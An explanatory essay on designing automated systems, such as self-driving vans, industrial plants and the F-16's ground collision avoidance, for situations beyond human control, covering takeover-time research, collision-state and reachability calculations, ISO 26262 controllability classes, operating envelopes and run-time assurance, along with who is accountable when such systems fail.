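# Designing automated systems for regions humans cannot control, and deciding who is accountable when they fail

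## What does it mean for humans to lose control of an automated system?

An automated system is a machine that carries out all or part of a task without a person directing each movement. Examples include aircraft autopilots, hospital infusion pumps, and the many cars that can now steer, brake and keep their distance on a motorway while the person in the driving seat watches the road, ready to step in. People usually supervise these systems, but at some moments the supervisor can do nothing useful because events move too fast, a signal arrives too late, or nobody can work out what the machine is doing. If harm follows, engineers need to know how the system could have stayed safe without human help, and employers, courts and the public want to know who should be held accountable.

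Suppose a driver supervises a self-steering van for a delivery company. She is the operator, the person who runs or supervises the system while it works. The designer is the firm, including its engineers, that specified, built and tested the automation. The delivery company is the operating organisation, which chose to use the van and sets the routes and hours. A regulator licensed the model for public roads. The lorry in front changes lane and reveals a broken-down car in the van's path. The automation does not brake. The driver has to take over without warning, brakes late and hits the car.

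Most people would look first at what she did, because her job was to watch the road. Whether she could have prevented the crash is a separate question that depends on what "control" means.

### The parts of control

In *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, Grote, Parker and Crowston draw on earlier psychological work to define control. A person has control when she understands what is happening, can predict what will happen next and can influence the outcome. This definition requires more than everyday speech does, where the driver had control if she could reach the wheel and the pedals. The paper, which offers a theory of how control and accountability can match among the people who develop and use AI, separates this meaning from managerial control, a firm's power to constrain what its employees do. The delivery company had managerial control over its driver but, at the moment of the crash,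 no control over the van.

Losing any one of the elements is enough to lose control. Suppose the van brakes hard on what looks to the driver like an empty road. The pedals work, and she can tell that the van will keep slowing, but she does not understand why. The sensors may have detected a deer at the verge, in which case pressing the accelerator is dangerous, or they may have misread a shadow, in which case it is sensible. Where roadworks have left two sets of lane markings, she loses prediction instead. She knows that the van follows painted lines and she can turn the wheel, but she cannot tell which lines it will follow until it moves, and by then it may be alongside a barrier. She may also understand and predict everything the van does but lack influence, because the brakes cannot stop it in time to avoid a collision.

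These elements are not fully independent. Grote (2011), in *Risk management from an organizational psychology perspective*, treats uncertainty as insufficient or ambiguous knowledge of causes and effects. She argues that uncertainty makes a situation less transparent and harder to predict, which leaves people without the influence they need to avoid damage. This fits the deer and roadworks examples, where the controls work but the driver has no good basis for deciding how to use them.

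*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can have this kind of control without being able to steer a particular machine. A commuter whose train reliably gets her to work, for example, has control over her journey even if she knows nothing about signalling. This definition suits questions about whole societies. It also implies that humans can lose control without any machine gaining it, because enough disruption can stop them from reliably achieving their goals. For a single operator, the narrower definition is more useful because it focuses on what she could have known and done at the moment of harm.

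### How people lose control

The simplest reason humans lose control of an automated system is lack of time. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of fuel injection in a car engine, which runs too fast for any person to watch and correct. This alarms nobody because engineers know in advance what the pump may and may not do and build those limits into the system, so no supervisor has to intervene.

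An operator who has plenty of time can still lose control if information is missing or late. A radio signal from Mars takes minutes to reach Earth, so an engineer who sees a rover rolling towards a ledge is seeing what happened minutes ago, and a command to stop will take minutes more to arrive. Chin and colleagues list more ordinary examples, such as sensors that distort, readings too coarse to show the problem and indicators that lag behind events.

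People cannot understand some automated behaviour even when they have all the information and enough time to read it. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a large language model, an AI system that generates text and code, changing a complex piece of software. A programmer can read every altered line. But even the software's active developers often miss the effects of such changes, so watching the changes in real time gives little protection. Tests can still catch errors, and a formal proof can sometimes rule them out, but neither is intervention by a human supervisor.

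The causes overlap. An engineer might work out a strange fault in a week, but a pilot with ten seconds effectively cannot understand it. Identifying the cause still matters because the remedies differ. For example, a better display may supply missing information, but it cannot speed up a fuel pump.

### No human, or not this one

It also matters whose control is at stake. At 120 kilometres an hour a van that brakes hard needs roughly 70 metres to stop, even if the brakes bite at once. If the broken-down car comes into view 50 metres ahead, with traffic on both sides, no driver avoids the collision, however skilled or alert. Conditions like these form a region beyond human control, in which the people supervising the system cannot prevent harm whatever they do. (Designers can sometimes calculate where such a region begins.)

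If the car is instead 150 metres ahead, an attentive driver who reacts in a second and a half stops with room to spare. A driver who has had nothing to do for an hour, and needs three seconds to understand what she sees, travels 100 metres before braking and hits the car. She also lacked control, but for reasons specific to her and her circumstances that afternoon.

Those reasons may be predictable. *Automation transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) describes how operators of highly automated cars may trust the automation too much because they are not aware enough that it can fail. They are then less aware of their surroundings in critical situations and drive less safely after an emergency takeover. So the label "human error" can be accurate about the driver's three seconds and still leave out what caused them. Training, shorter shifts or an earlier warning might have helped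 her at 150 metres, but at 50 metres only a change to the van, its speed or the conditions of its use could have prevented the crash.

Chin and colleagues argue that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. One person may have lost control while another still has it, and someone can lose control of a detail without losing control of the larger goal. The designer could not apply the brakes that afternoon, but months earlier its engineers could have set a longer following distance, which would have brought the stationary car into view sooner. "Beyond human control" therefore describes the position of the people supervising the system while it runs, and someone may still have been able to prevent the harm earlier.

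### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

After the crash, the driver's manager, the police and perhaps a judge will want an explanation from her. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship of this kind, between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor may be a person or an organisation, and a forum may be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office.

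Bovens concludes that the possibility of a sanction belongs in the definition of accountability, whether or not the forum ever imposes one, because without it the actor is merely handing over information. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions". An ombudsman often has no formal power to punish and can still be very effective in getting people redress, and an official may face no consequence beyond having to explain herself in front of television cameras.

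Transparency alone does not meet this standard. A carmaker may publish its crash statistics, but no particular body has to examine them. The firm is accountable to a road safety authority if that authority can summon its engineers, question them and order a recall. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from consultation because people account for their conduct after the fact, though he adds that accountability also serves prevention. He was writing about the public bodies of the European Union, but his definition is not limited to them, and Grote and colleagues apply it to the developers and users of AI.

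A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to praise or blame her for it, even if she does not have to answer to any forum. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it.

Accountability, liability and blame for the same crash can fall on different people. The driver may have to explain herself to an inquiry that then clears her, in which case she was accountable but not to blame. The delivery company may have to pay for the damage even though none of its managers did anything wrong, since many legal systems make employers liable for harm their employees cause at work. An engineer who knew of a braking flaw, kept quiet about it and retired is to blame even if nobody ever calls him to explain.

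In everyday usage, "accountability" and "responsibility" are interchangeable, and some languages make them hard to separate. Bovens notes that German, Dutch and French, among others, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not yet distinguish it from responsibility. The overlap matters when reading Grote, a work psychologist at ETH Zürich, because she states her proposal about the limits of control in terms of "responsibility", while her later work with Parker and Crowston uses "accountability" in Bovens's sense.

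### Human-centred automation

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long had a principle for situations like the driver's, which they call human-centred automation. They argue that the operator must be in control because people remain responsible for how a machine functions, however much of the task it performs, and cannot meet that responsibility without control.

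Grote and colleagues call the same idea "human-in-the-loop" and cite, among others, Charles Billings, who worked on aviation. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone*, David Abbink similarly argues that responsibility belongs to people, never to an "autonomous system", so users must have a realistic chance to intervene. Otherwise, he warns, engineers automate whatever they can and leave the end user to handle the rest.

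To apply the principle, designers should divide the work so that people and machines each do what they are good at, make the machine's workings clear enough for the operator to follow, and give the operator a way to correct the machine. Grote and colleagues observe that these conditions are easiest to meet when the algorithms are simple. Manheim and Homewood describe how some organisations apply the principle only as a formality, putting a person into an automated system that nobody built to use that person's judgement.

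When operators are accountable for more than they can control, human-centred automation gives them more control. Another possible remedy is to move some of the accountability to other parties. Grote's proposal relies on this remedy where designers cannot increase the operator's control any further. Whether moving accountability would be fair is a separate moral question.

### Grote's premise of partial non-controllability

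Grote doubts that operators can always have the control that human-centred automation promises them, though she does not dispute that humans are responsible for automated systems, whatever the degree of automation. The doubt goes back at least to 2009, when *Management of Uncertainty* (Grote, 2009) included a chapter on the limits to control in automated systems. A German chapter of the same year, *Die Grenzen der Kontrollierbarkeit komplexer Systeme*, is about the limits to controlling complex systems in general. In 2011 she and Johannes Weyer of TU Dortmund organised a workshop for researchers and practitioners. *Control and accountability in highly-automated systems* (Marsden, 2011) summarises the discussion, with an emphasis on accountability. *Beyond human-centred automation* (Grote, Weyer and Stanton, 2014), an editorial in *Ergonomics*, covers human-machine interaction in "multi-layered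 networks", a wider setting than one operator at one machine.

Grote gives several reasons for thinking that complete control is unattainable. People are fallible, and accidents show that operators do lose control. Technical systems also keep growing more complex, and at some point their complexity limits control, however good the designer's intentions. In her 2011 article, she adds that many organisations try to minimise uncertainty through detailed plans and close monitoring, and treat every deviation from the plan as a sign that they need more of both. She argues that this works only where overall uncertainty is low. Where it is high, attempts to design it out will fail, and the people on the spot need the means to cope with it.

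Another of her reasons is that if the people who build and introduce technology see humans chiefly as a source of risk, that belief can become self-fulfilling. With the van, engineers who think drivers are unreliable might automate as much of the driving as they can. The driver is left to watch and to do whatever the engineers could not automate, which tends to be the hard part. The driver then gets less practice and has a poorer grasp of what the van is doing at any given moment. When the automation fails, the driver performs badly, and the engineers take this as proof that drivers are unreliable and that they should automate more. On this account, some loss of control comes from design choices and could be avoided by making different ones, while the rest comes from complexity.

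Grote therefore proposes that designers start from a different premise, partial non-controllability, and assume that no one can control some of a system's behaviour. Because this non-controllability is only partial, she is not claiming that technology as a whole has escaped human control, and the premise does not require designers to withhold control that they could give operators.

The main change for operators is that they would receive systematic information about the limits of control. The delivery driver, for instance, might learn that in dense traffic at motorway speed she cannot count on avoiding an obstacle that the van fails to detect. A conventional manual might simply tell her to stay alert at all times. Grote expects such information to help operators deal with opaque systems and with uncertainty. She also expects it to relieve them of some of their responsibility, but this is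 open to dispute, since a warning can also be a reason to expect more of the person who received it.

Designers, regulators and the organisations that operate the systems would have to accept more responsibility for the use of technology whose complexity nobody can entirely master. In the case of the van, the designer would have to say where the driver's control ends, the delivery company would have to justify sending her into those conditions, and the regulator would have to justify licensing a vehicle it knew had such limits. Grote treats this as part of what she calls a politics of uncertainty, which applies to society at large as well as to individual firms. Companies and regulators would deliberately give up the pretence that somebody is always in control before making decisions about automation.

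## How can designers find where human control ends?

When engineers know how a machine moves, they can often calculate when failure becomes unavoidable. They first describe the machine's state, a list of the present conditions that affect what can happen next, expressed as numbers. For a car heading towards an obstacle on a straight road, the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed are enough. Each combination of distance and speed is one point on a map that engineers call the state space. Some points are failures, such as a distance of zero at any speed above zero. A state is lost if no available action can avoid failure from it, even if the failure hasn't happened yet.

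*The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, two metres from a wall. The vehicle has not hit anything yet, but a collision is already inevitable because it cannot stop or turn in time.

### Lost states

Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. Fraichard and Asama, in *Inevitable collision states*, define it as a state from which the robot eventually hits something whatever path it follows. Their definition takes into account how the robot can move and how the obstacles move. If F is the set of failures and x(t) is the state at time t, the set L of lost states is:

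L = { x(0) : for every possible sequence of actions, x(t) is in F at some time t > 0 }

The words "for every" make this test demanding. A state is not lost if any sequence of actions avoids failure, even one that no driver would think of.

The lost region can be far larger than the set of failures. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If no manoeuvre can keep it from eventually hitting a wall, every position inside the cave is lost, even those some way from the nearest wall. Positions outside the cave are also lost if the aeroplane can no longer avoid entering it.

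The viability kernel describes the same boundary from the safe side. It is the largest set of states from which a system can avoid failure indefinitely if someone or something takes the right actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes that the system fails within a finite time from any state outside the kernel.

Engineers can find the boundary by starting from the failures and calculating backwards in time to collect every state that could lead to one. These states form the backward reachable set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains the calculation as a game in which one player steers the system away from failure and the other steers towards it. With two aircraft, failure might mean coming within five miles of each other, the horizontal separation that American rules require. The first player flies one aircraft as well as possible, and the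 second flies the other as badly as possible. Since real pilots rarely do the worst thing available, the set includes states from which the aircraft might well stay apart. A system kept outside the set is guaranteed to avoid these failures, as long as the model is right.

*A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) describes avoiding inevitable collision states as an accepted definition of safety in planning for self-driving vehicles. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) cites work that uses these states to decide when automatic emergency braking should start.

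These definitions all count every action the machine could physically carry out. A human supervisor has fewer actions available because she needs time to notice what is happening and decide how to respond. To find where her control ends, a designer can keep the same map but count only the actions she could take in time. The lost region then grows to include the states from which the machine could still avoid failure but she could not make it do so.

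### A car at 30 metres per second

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary obstacle, with no room to steer around it. On a dry road it can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 900 / 16, or about 56 metres.

Whoever brakes also needs time to react, and the car covers 30 metres in every second of delay. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the total distance is:

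d = vt + v²/2a

If the machine takes 0.3 seconds to react, an attentive driver 1.5 seconds and a driver who has stopped paying attention 5 seconds, the car needs about 65, 101 and 206 metres to stop, respectively. These distances divide the road into four zones.

| Distance when the obstacle comes into view | Who can stop in time |
|---|---|
| Under 65 m | Nobody |
| 65 to 101 m | Only the machine |
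| 101 to 206 m | The machine or an attentive driver |
| Over 206 m | Anyone, including the disengaged driver |

When the obstacle is between 56 and 65 metres away, the brakes could still stop the car, but neither the machine nor a driver would apply them soon enough. The region beyond human control extends to 101 metres, because even a driver who does everything right will hit an obstacle closer than that. Between 101 and 206 metres, the outcome depends on the driver's condition, as it did for the delivery driver at 150 metres.

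These boundaries depend heavily on speed because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Halving the speed to 15 metres per second cuts the three stopping distances to about 19, 37 and 89 metres. Even the disengaged driver could then just stop for an obstacle that appeared 90 metres ahead, which only the machine could have done at 30 metres per second.

A designer can also use the formula to find how much delay a situation allows. If the car's sensors identify a stationary vehicle at 150 metres, subtracting the braking distance leaves 94 metres, which gives the driver 3.1 seconds to start braking. Whether that is enough depends on how people behave.

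### How long drivers take

The delays in the example are assumptions, but researchers have measured many real ones. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers, in which a car asks its driver to resume control. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 per cent.

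The largest set of figures in their review comes from Zhang and colleagues' *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies. Its 520 average takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. On the road in the example, a driver who took 2.72 seconds to take over would need 138 metres to stop, and one who took 19.79 seconds would need 650 metres.

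By this measure, 1.5 seconds is optimistic for someone who has handed over the driving, and 5 seconds is slower than typical. But Liang and colleagues also discuss 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. The average was only 1.14 seconds overall and ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer. Most takeover research uses driving simulators, and the reviewers caution that results from real cars can differ substantially.

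Averages also hide the slow drivers. Takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a minority taking much longer. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that each of the 520 figures is an average over a group, so individual drivers may have been far slower. The meta-analysis found that the average and the spread rise together, so conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to make takeover times less predictable.

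Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured this variation by prompting 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. Each driver used the car once while monitoring the system and once while reading a newspaper, and the drivers were slower and more variable when reading. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 30 metres per second, the slowest driver would have travelled 771 metres before taking control.

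That driver might have been much faster in an emergency. Nobody in this experiment was under time pressure, and people take longer when they have time to spare. One study listed by Liang and colleagues gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds before the car reached its limit, and they took over in an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively. A long takeover time may therefore reflect a driver's choice, so designers should not treat the slowest times in relaxed conditions as the limit of human ability.

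Two other features of the measurements overstate how well drivers would perform in the braking example. Timing starts when the car sends a request to take over, but if the automation has not detected the obstacle, it sends no request. The meta-analysis found that drivers who received no request responded about 0.6 seconds later on average. Timing also stops at the driver's first input, whereas the formula assumes full braking from that moment, so a driver who presses the pedal gently at first needs more road to stop.

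Researchers have tried to use these results to recommend a warning time, and the recommendations in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds. Experimenters often use 7 seconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 210 metres in that time, so the automation would have to recognise the problem from that far away. Even then, one of the reviewed experiments found that drivers had low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was around them and what was about to happen. But drivers may see no reason for a much earlier warning and treat it as a false alarm.

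### How a safety standard counts on the driver

Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, trace the idea of judging controllability to the Cooper-Harper scale of 1969. Aviation engineers asked pilots to rate an aircraft's handling on this ten-point scale, which is built around the question "Is it controllable?" The car industry asks a similar question about drivers as a population.

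Car engineers can estimate where human control ends using ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. They list the dangerous events that a malfunction could cause, such as a car failing to brake for stationary traffic on a motorway. For each event, they estimate how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in that situation, and how many drivers or other road users could avoid the harm. The last estimate determines the event's controllability class.

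| Class | Description | Share of people able to avoid harm | Integrity level at the worst severity and exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone | None required |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% | D |

The integrity level runs from A to D and determines how strictly the firm must develop and test the system. The target for random hardware failures that could cause the dangerous event is below one in 100 million hours of operation at level D and one in 10 million at level C. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so a camera that works as specified but cannot pick out a grey car in fog falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448.

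In effect, the classes treat the driver as a safety component. The more drivers the engineers expect to cope, the less they have to demand of the electronics. If they overestimate drivers, they will build a weaker system for exactly the situations where drivers cannot make up for it.

Slow drivers greatly increase the warning distance a designer must provide. Suppose drivers' delays follow a right-skewed (log-normal) distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and an average of 2.8, close to the average in the meta-analysis. If the standard deviation is 1.3 seconds, similar to those in several takeover experiments, one driver in ten would take more than 4.5 seconds and one in a hundred more than 7.1. Half of all drivers could stop within 131 metres, but the designer would need about 190 metres of warning to claim C2 and 270 metres to claim C1.

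Evidence for the better classes is also hard to collect. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of drivers can cope, an experimenter needs 29 randomly chosen drivers, all of whom succeed. To conclude the same about 99 per cent of drivers, the experimenter needs 299. Eriksson and Stanton's 26 drivers would have been slightly too few for even the 90 per cent claim, had they all passed such a test. Small studies can show that a situation is hard to control, but not that nearly everyone can manage it.

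### Why supervising makes people slower and less able

Automation partly causes a driver's delay. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly about industrial plants, where operators watched an automatic process and took over when it went wrong. She anticipated Grote's point that automation leaves the operator with the hard parts of the job, and explained why it can also make those parts harder.

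One reason is that physical skills fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and sets the process swinging around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. When she takes over, she may not be able to tell whether a strange response comes from a fault or from her own clumsy correction. The process is also probably already behaving abnormally by then, so it calls for more skill than usual.

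Bainbridge thought that knowledge fades in a similar way, because people retrieve what they use often. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that practice.

Operators also lose track of what is happening. Bainbridge noted that manual operators in some plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has had no such preparation and must act on minimal information. An experiment by Körber and colleagues, summarised by Liang and colleagues, suggests how much this matters in driving. Younger and older drivers in an automated car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour heard a request to take over 7 seconds before the car reached its limit. The experimenters varied the traffic and had the drivers either hold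 a phone conversation or do nothing else.

Younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. With a phone conversation, they took 2.76 and 3.66 seconds. Dense traffic added about 0.9 seconds, and the conversation added less than 0.2. Older drivers showed much the same pattern. This may be because a driver with more vehicles around her has more to work out before she can act safely. In the braking example, the extra 0.9 seconds adds 27 metres to the distance she needs, and in dense traffic the car ahead is likely to be close.

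Monitoring is hard to sustain. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies by Mackworth, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. The problem is underload, meaning that the task demands too little to hold their attention. Making operators keep a written log does not solve it, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Operators also become complacent when automation has worked acceptably for a long time. They stop checking it closely, which is a reasonable response to their experience until the automation fails.

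Some experimental evidence suggests that doing a task keeps people more alert to failures than watching it. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a tribute to Bainbridge by a former US National Transportation Safety Board employee, describes work by Wickens and Kessel. Their participants detected system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored automation controlling it.

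Automation can also use up the time an operator has to act. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. For example, if a valve slowly sticks, the controller might open a second valve to keep the pressure steady, so the operator sees a normal reading. Once the second valve is fully open, the controller can no longer compensate. The pressure suddenly changes, and the operator has seconds to deal with a fault that began an hour earlier.

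In other cases the operator could not check the automation even with perfect attention. Firms often install a computer because it decides faster than a person and considers more factors. Bainbridge concluded that nobody can then check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, and that the human monitor has "been given an impossible task". Trying to check everything may also make performance worse. She described an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid had this effect, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

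Car makers face these problems most sharply at the boundary between two levels of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, she may look away but must take over when the car signals. Flemisch and colleagues describe an "unsafe valley" between these levels. One interpretation is that a very capable Level 2 car encourages its driver to relax by giving her little to do, while its design still depends on her noticing a failure at once. In the example, the designer assumes she will respond in 1.5 seconds, although using the car encourages a response time closer to 5 seconds.

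These losses vary with practice and with whether drivers are holding a device. Across the experiments in the meta-analysis, drivers took over about one second faster the second time than the first, while those holding a device such as a phone were about 1.3 seconds slower. At 30 metres per second, practice shortened the distance travelled before takeover by about 30 metres, and a handheld device lengthened it by about 40. So part of the region that looks uncontrollable with one group of drivers may be controllable by another. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which needs intervention least often, may need the greatest investment in training.

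### When the calculated boundary is wrong

Even if engineers know how a system moves, the calculation can be too large to carry out. Bansal and colleagues explain that the usual method divides each variable into steps and works through every combination, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 steps per variable, the two variables in the braking example give 10,000 combinations, while eight variables give ten million billion. LaValle wrote that, for the more complicated problems robots face, there was no practical way to determine accurately whether a state was lost.

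*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that a viability kernel computed on a grid may include unsafe states, and offers a method that always errs on the side of caution. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that nobody can in general ensure that a robot stays safe forever among moving obstacles, though its method does so in two special cases.

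More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to estimate the boundary. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, estimated it for an eight-variable model of a car near the limit of its tyres' grip. Software on a full-sized car compared each command with the estimated boundary and overrode the driver when necessary. They told a professional driver to try to leave the marked course, and the car stayed within it in every session. They still call their boundary uncertified because a network only approximates the true one.

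Their simulations tested what happens when the software's model uses the wrong value for the friction between tyres and road. The true value on the test surface was 0.92. An error of about 0.10 did no harm. The simulated car left the course in 40 per cent of trials when the assumed value was 0.20 too low, and in 43 per cent when it was 0.20 too high. With an error of 0.30, it left the course in about 90 per cent. Underestimating grip could cause failures because the software intervened as if grip were scarce, and its corrections sometimes took the car off the course. On a more slippery surface, with a true value of 0.72, overestimating grip was clearly worse. Assuming 0.92 led to failure in 73 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent for assuming 0.52.

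The braking example is similarly sensitive. If rain halves the available deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, an attentive driver needs 158 metres to stop instead of 101. On a dry road she could have stopped before reaching an obstacle 110 metres away, but in the rain she hits it at about 70 kilometres an hour. A designer who has told her that she can control the car in that situation has misinformed her.

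A safety margin can protect designers only against errors they have anticipated. *ConDR* (2026) tested this in a simulated chase by making the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the model assumed. The evader's collision rate held steady until the error was roughly as large as the margin, then rose. Larger margins also made the calculated region match the true one less closely.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, also notes that a safety guarantee may no longer hold if the system perceives its surroundings too slowly. More generally, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states that such a guarantee holds only where the model and assumptions behind it hold.

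For many systems, nobody has a suitable model. A programmer who reviews a language model's changes to a large piece of software has no measures like distance and speed from which to calculate the last moment to step in. Organisations are similar. *Striving for safety* (Flach, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) applies two ideas from control engineering to them. Observability is the ability to monitor the state of a system, and controllability is the ability to move it from one state to another. The paper discusses fast-food restaurants whose floor cleaner works only in cold water. Of the employees who used it, 62 per cent reported mixing it with warm or hot water, which leaves floors more slippery. Managers had the authority to correct this but were generally absent during the night shift, when much of the mopping was done. Asking who can see a problem and who can act on it can reveal a gap in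 control, but it does not give the designer a boundary in metres or seconds.

The person is the hardest part to model. The car in Sahin and colleagues' tests estimated its own position 200 times a second, but a car cannot measure how long its driver will take to respond. Liang and colleagues propose adapting warning times to a prediction for each driver. They found good support for predictions based on traffic and on the driver's use of the wheel and pedals. Measures of what the driver is thinking about, such as heart rate, are still at an early stage and easily disturbed by movement. If the designer assumes a response time of 1.5 seconds and the driver needs 3, the boundary of her control is 45 metres further from the hazard than calculated.

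## How can a system stay safe where no human can intervene?

Even if people can only partly control an automated system, as Grote assumes, its designer still has to keep it from hurting anyone. Once she knows roughly where the operator's control ends, she can keep the system out of the region beyond it, let the machine act alone there, guard a complex controller with a simpler one, or give the system a safe state to retreat to. Designs usually combine these methods because each leaves gaps.

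### Keeping the system out of the region

A speed limit is the simplest example. The attentive driver in the last section needed 101 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, but only 37 from 15. If the bends on a route hide obstacles until they are 60 metres away, an attentive driver can stop a self-driving van in time if it is capped at 15 metres per second, but not if it takes the bends at 30. Car makers call the permitted combination of roads, speeds, weather and light the operational design domain. It is one kind of operating envelope, the limits on inputs, outputs and conditions within which a system may act.

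The word "envelope" comes from robotics, where a factory robot's work envelope is the space its arm can reach. Factories often mark this space with stripes on the floor, and if everyone stays out, the robot does not need to cope with people. Robbins, in *AI and the path to envelopment*, proposed treating opaque AI similarly, by constraining the surroundings in which it works instead of requiring that people can follow its reasoning. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) sets out Robbins's five kinds of envelope.

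| Envelope | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Where the system operates | A robot vacuum cleaner stays indoors, so it never meets a puddle |
| Training data | What the system learns from | Developers remove examples that repeat social stereotypes |
| Input | What data the system receives | A clothing recommender takes weather data only from good sources |
| Output | What the system may do | A self-driving car cannot choose to speed |
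| Function | What people may use the system for | A home assistant handles only a few domestic tasks |

Asatiani and colleagues studied eight machine-learning projects at the Danish Business Authority, which registers companies and checks their accounts. One model checked whether documents were signed. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the toy as a signed document. Its training data contained only black-and-white documents, so its output for anything else was unpredictable. The agency then added a filter in front of the model to reject pictures of anything except paper documents.

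The agency also freezes its models, which change only when staff retrain them. A machine-learning system that keeps learning from new data during use may differ in June from the version engineers tested in January. However, a frozen model does not adapt as the world changes. One case worker recalled a wave of fraud among bakeries. Searching for more bakeries would later have been useless, because the businesses had moved on to selling flowers or making computers.

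A case worker checks every decision the agency's customer-facing models suggest. This works because she can see whether a document is signed, and the decision waits until she has checked. Nobody can review an emergency stop that way. The study also covers only one public body and relies mainly on interviews, so it shows that staff found envelopes workable but does not measure how much harm the envelopes prevented.

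Envelopes fail when the system does not detect that it has left them. A rule that the van may drive itself only on dry roads protects nobody if its sensors cannot recognise a wet road. The designer may also have drawn the limits badly. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, point out that engineers may be unable to describe everything that can happen in the conditions they have approved. Some systems also have to pass through the region to do their job.

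### Acting without the human

In the last section's example, only the machine could stop the car in time when the obstacle was between 65 and 101 metres away. Automatic emergency braking exists for such cases. Many airliners have a similar safeguard called flight-envelope protection, in which computers limit how far the pilot can raise the nose or bank the wings, so that a hasty command does not stall the aircraft.

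*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

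The system repeatedly predicts the path the jet would take if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes over when the two come too close. The hard part was choosing how close, because acting early leaves more margin but also interrupts pilots flying low on purpose. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they stopped feeling comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not disturb an alert pilot if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

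The system's designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. The system stays inactive during landing and refuelling, and pilots can turn it off.

A system with this much authority can also cause a crash. If the jet's navigation unit failed, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore monitors the equipment it depends on and does not start a recovery if any of that equipment has failed, even though an unconscious pilot would then have no protection.

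### Guarding a complex controller with a simple one

Collision avoidance in the F-16 is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, well-tested safeguard checks a more complex controller while the system runs. The complex or "primary" controller may be a pilot or a neural network. A monitor watches what it is about to do, and a backup controller is ready with a safe alternative. In its basic form, known as the Simplex architecture, the safeguard repeats these steps many times a second:

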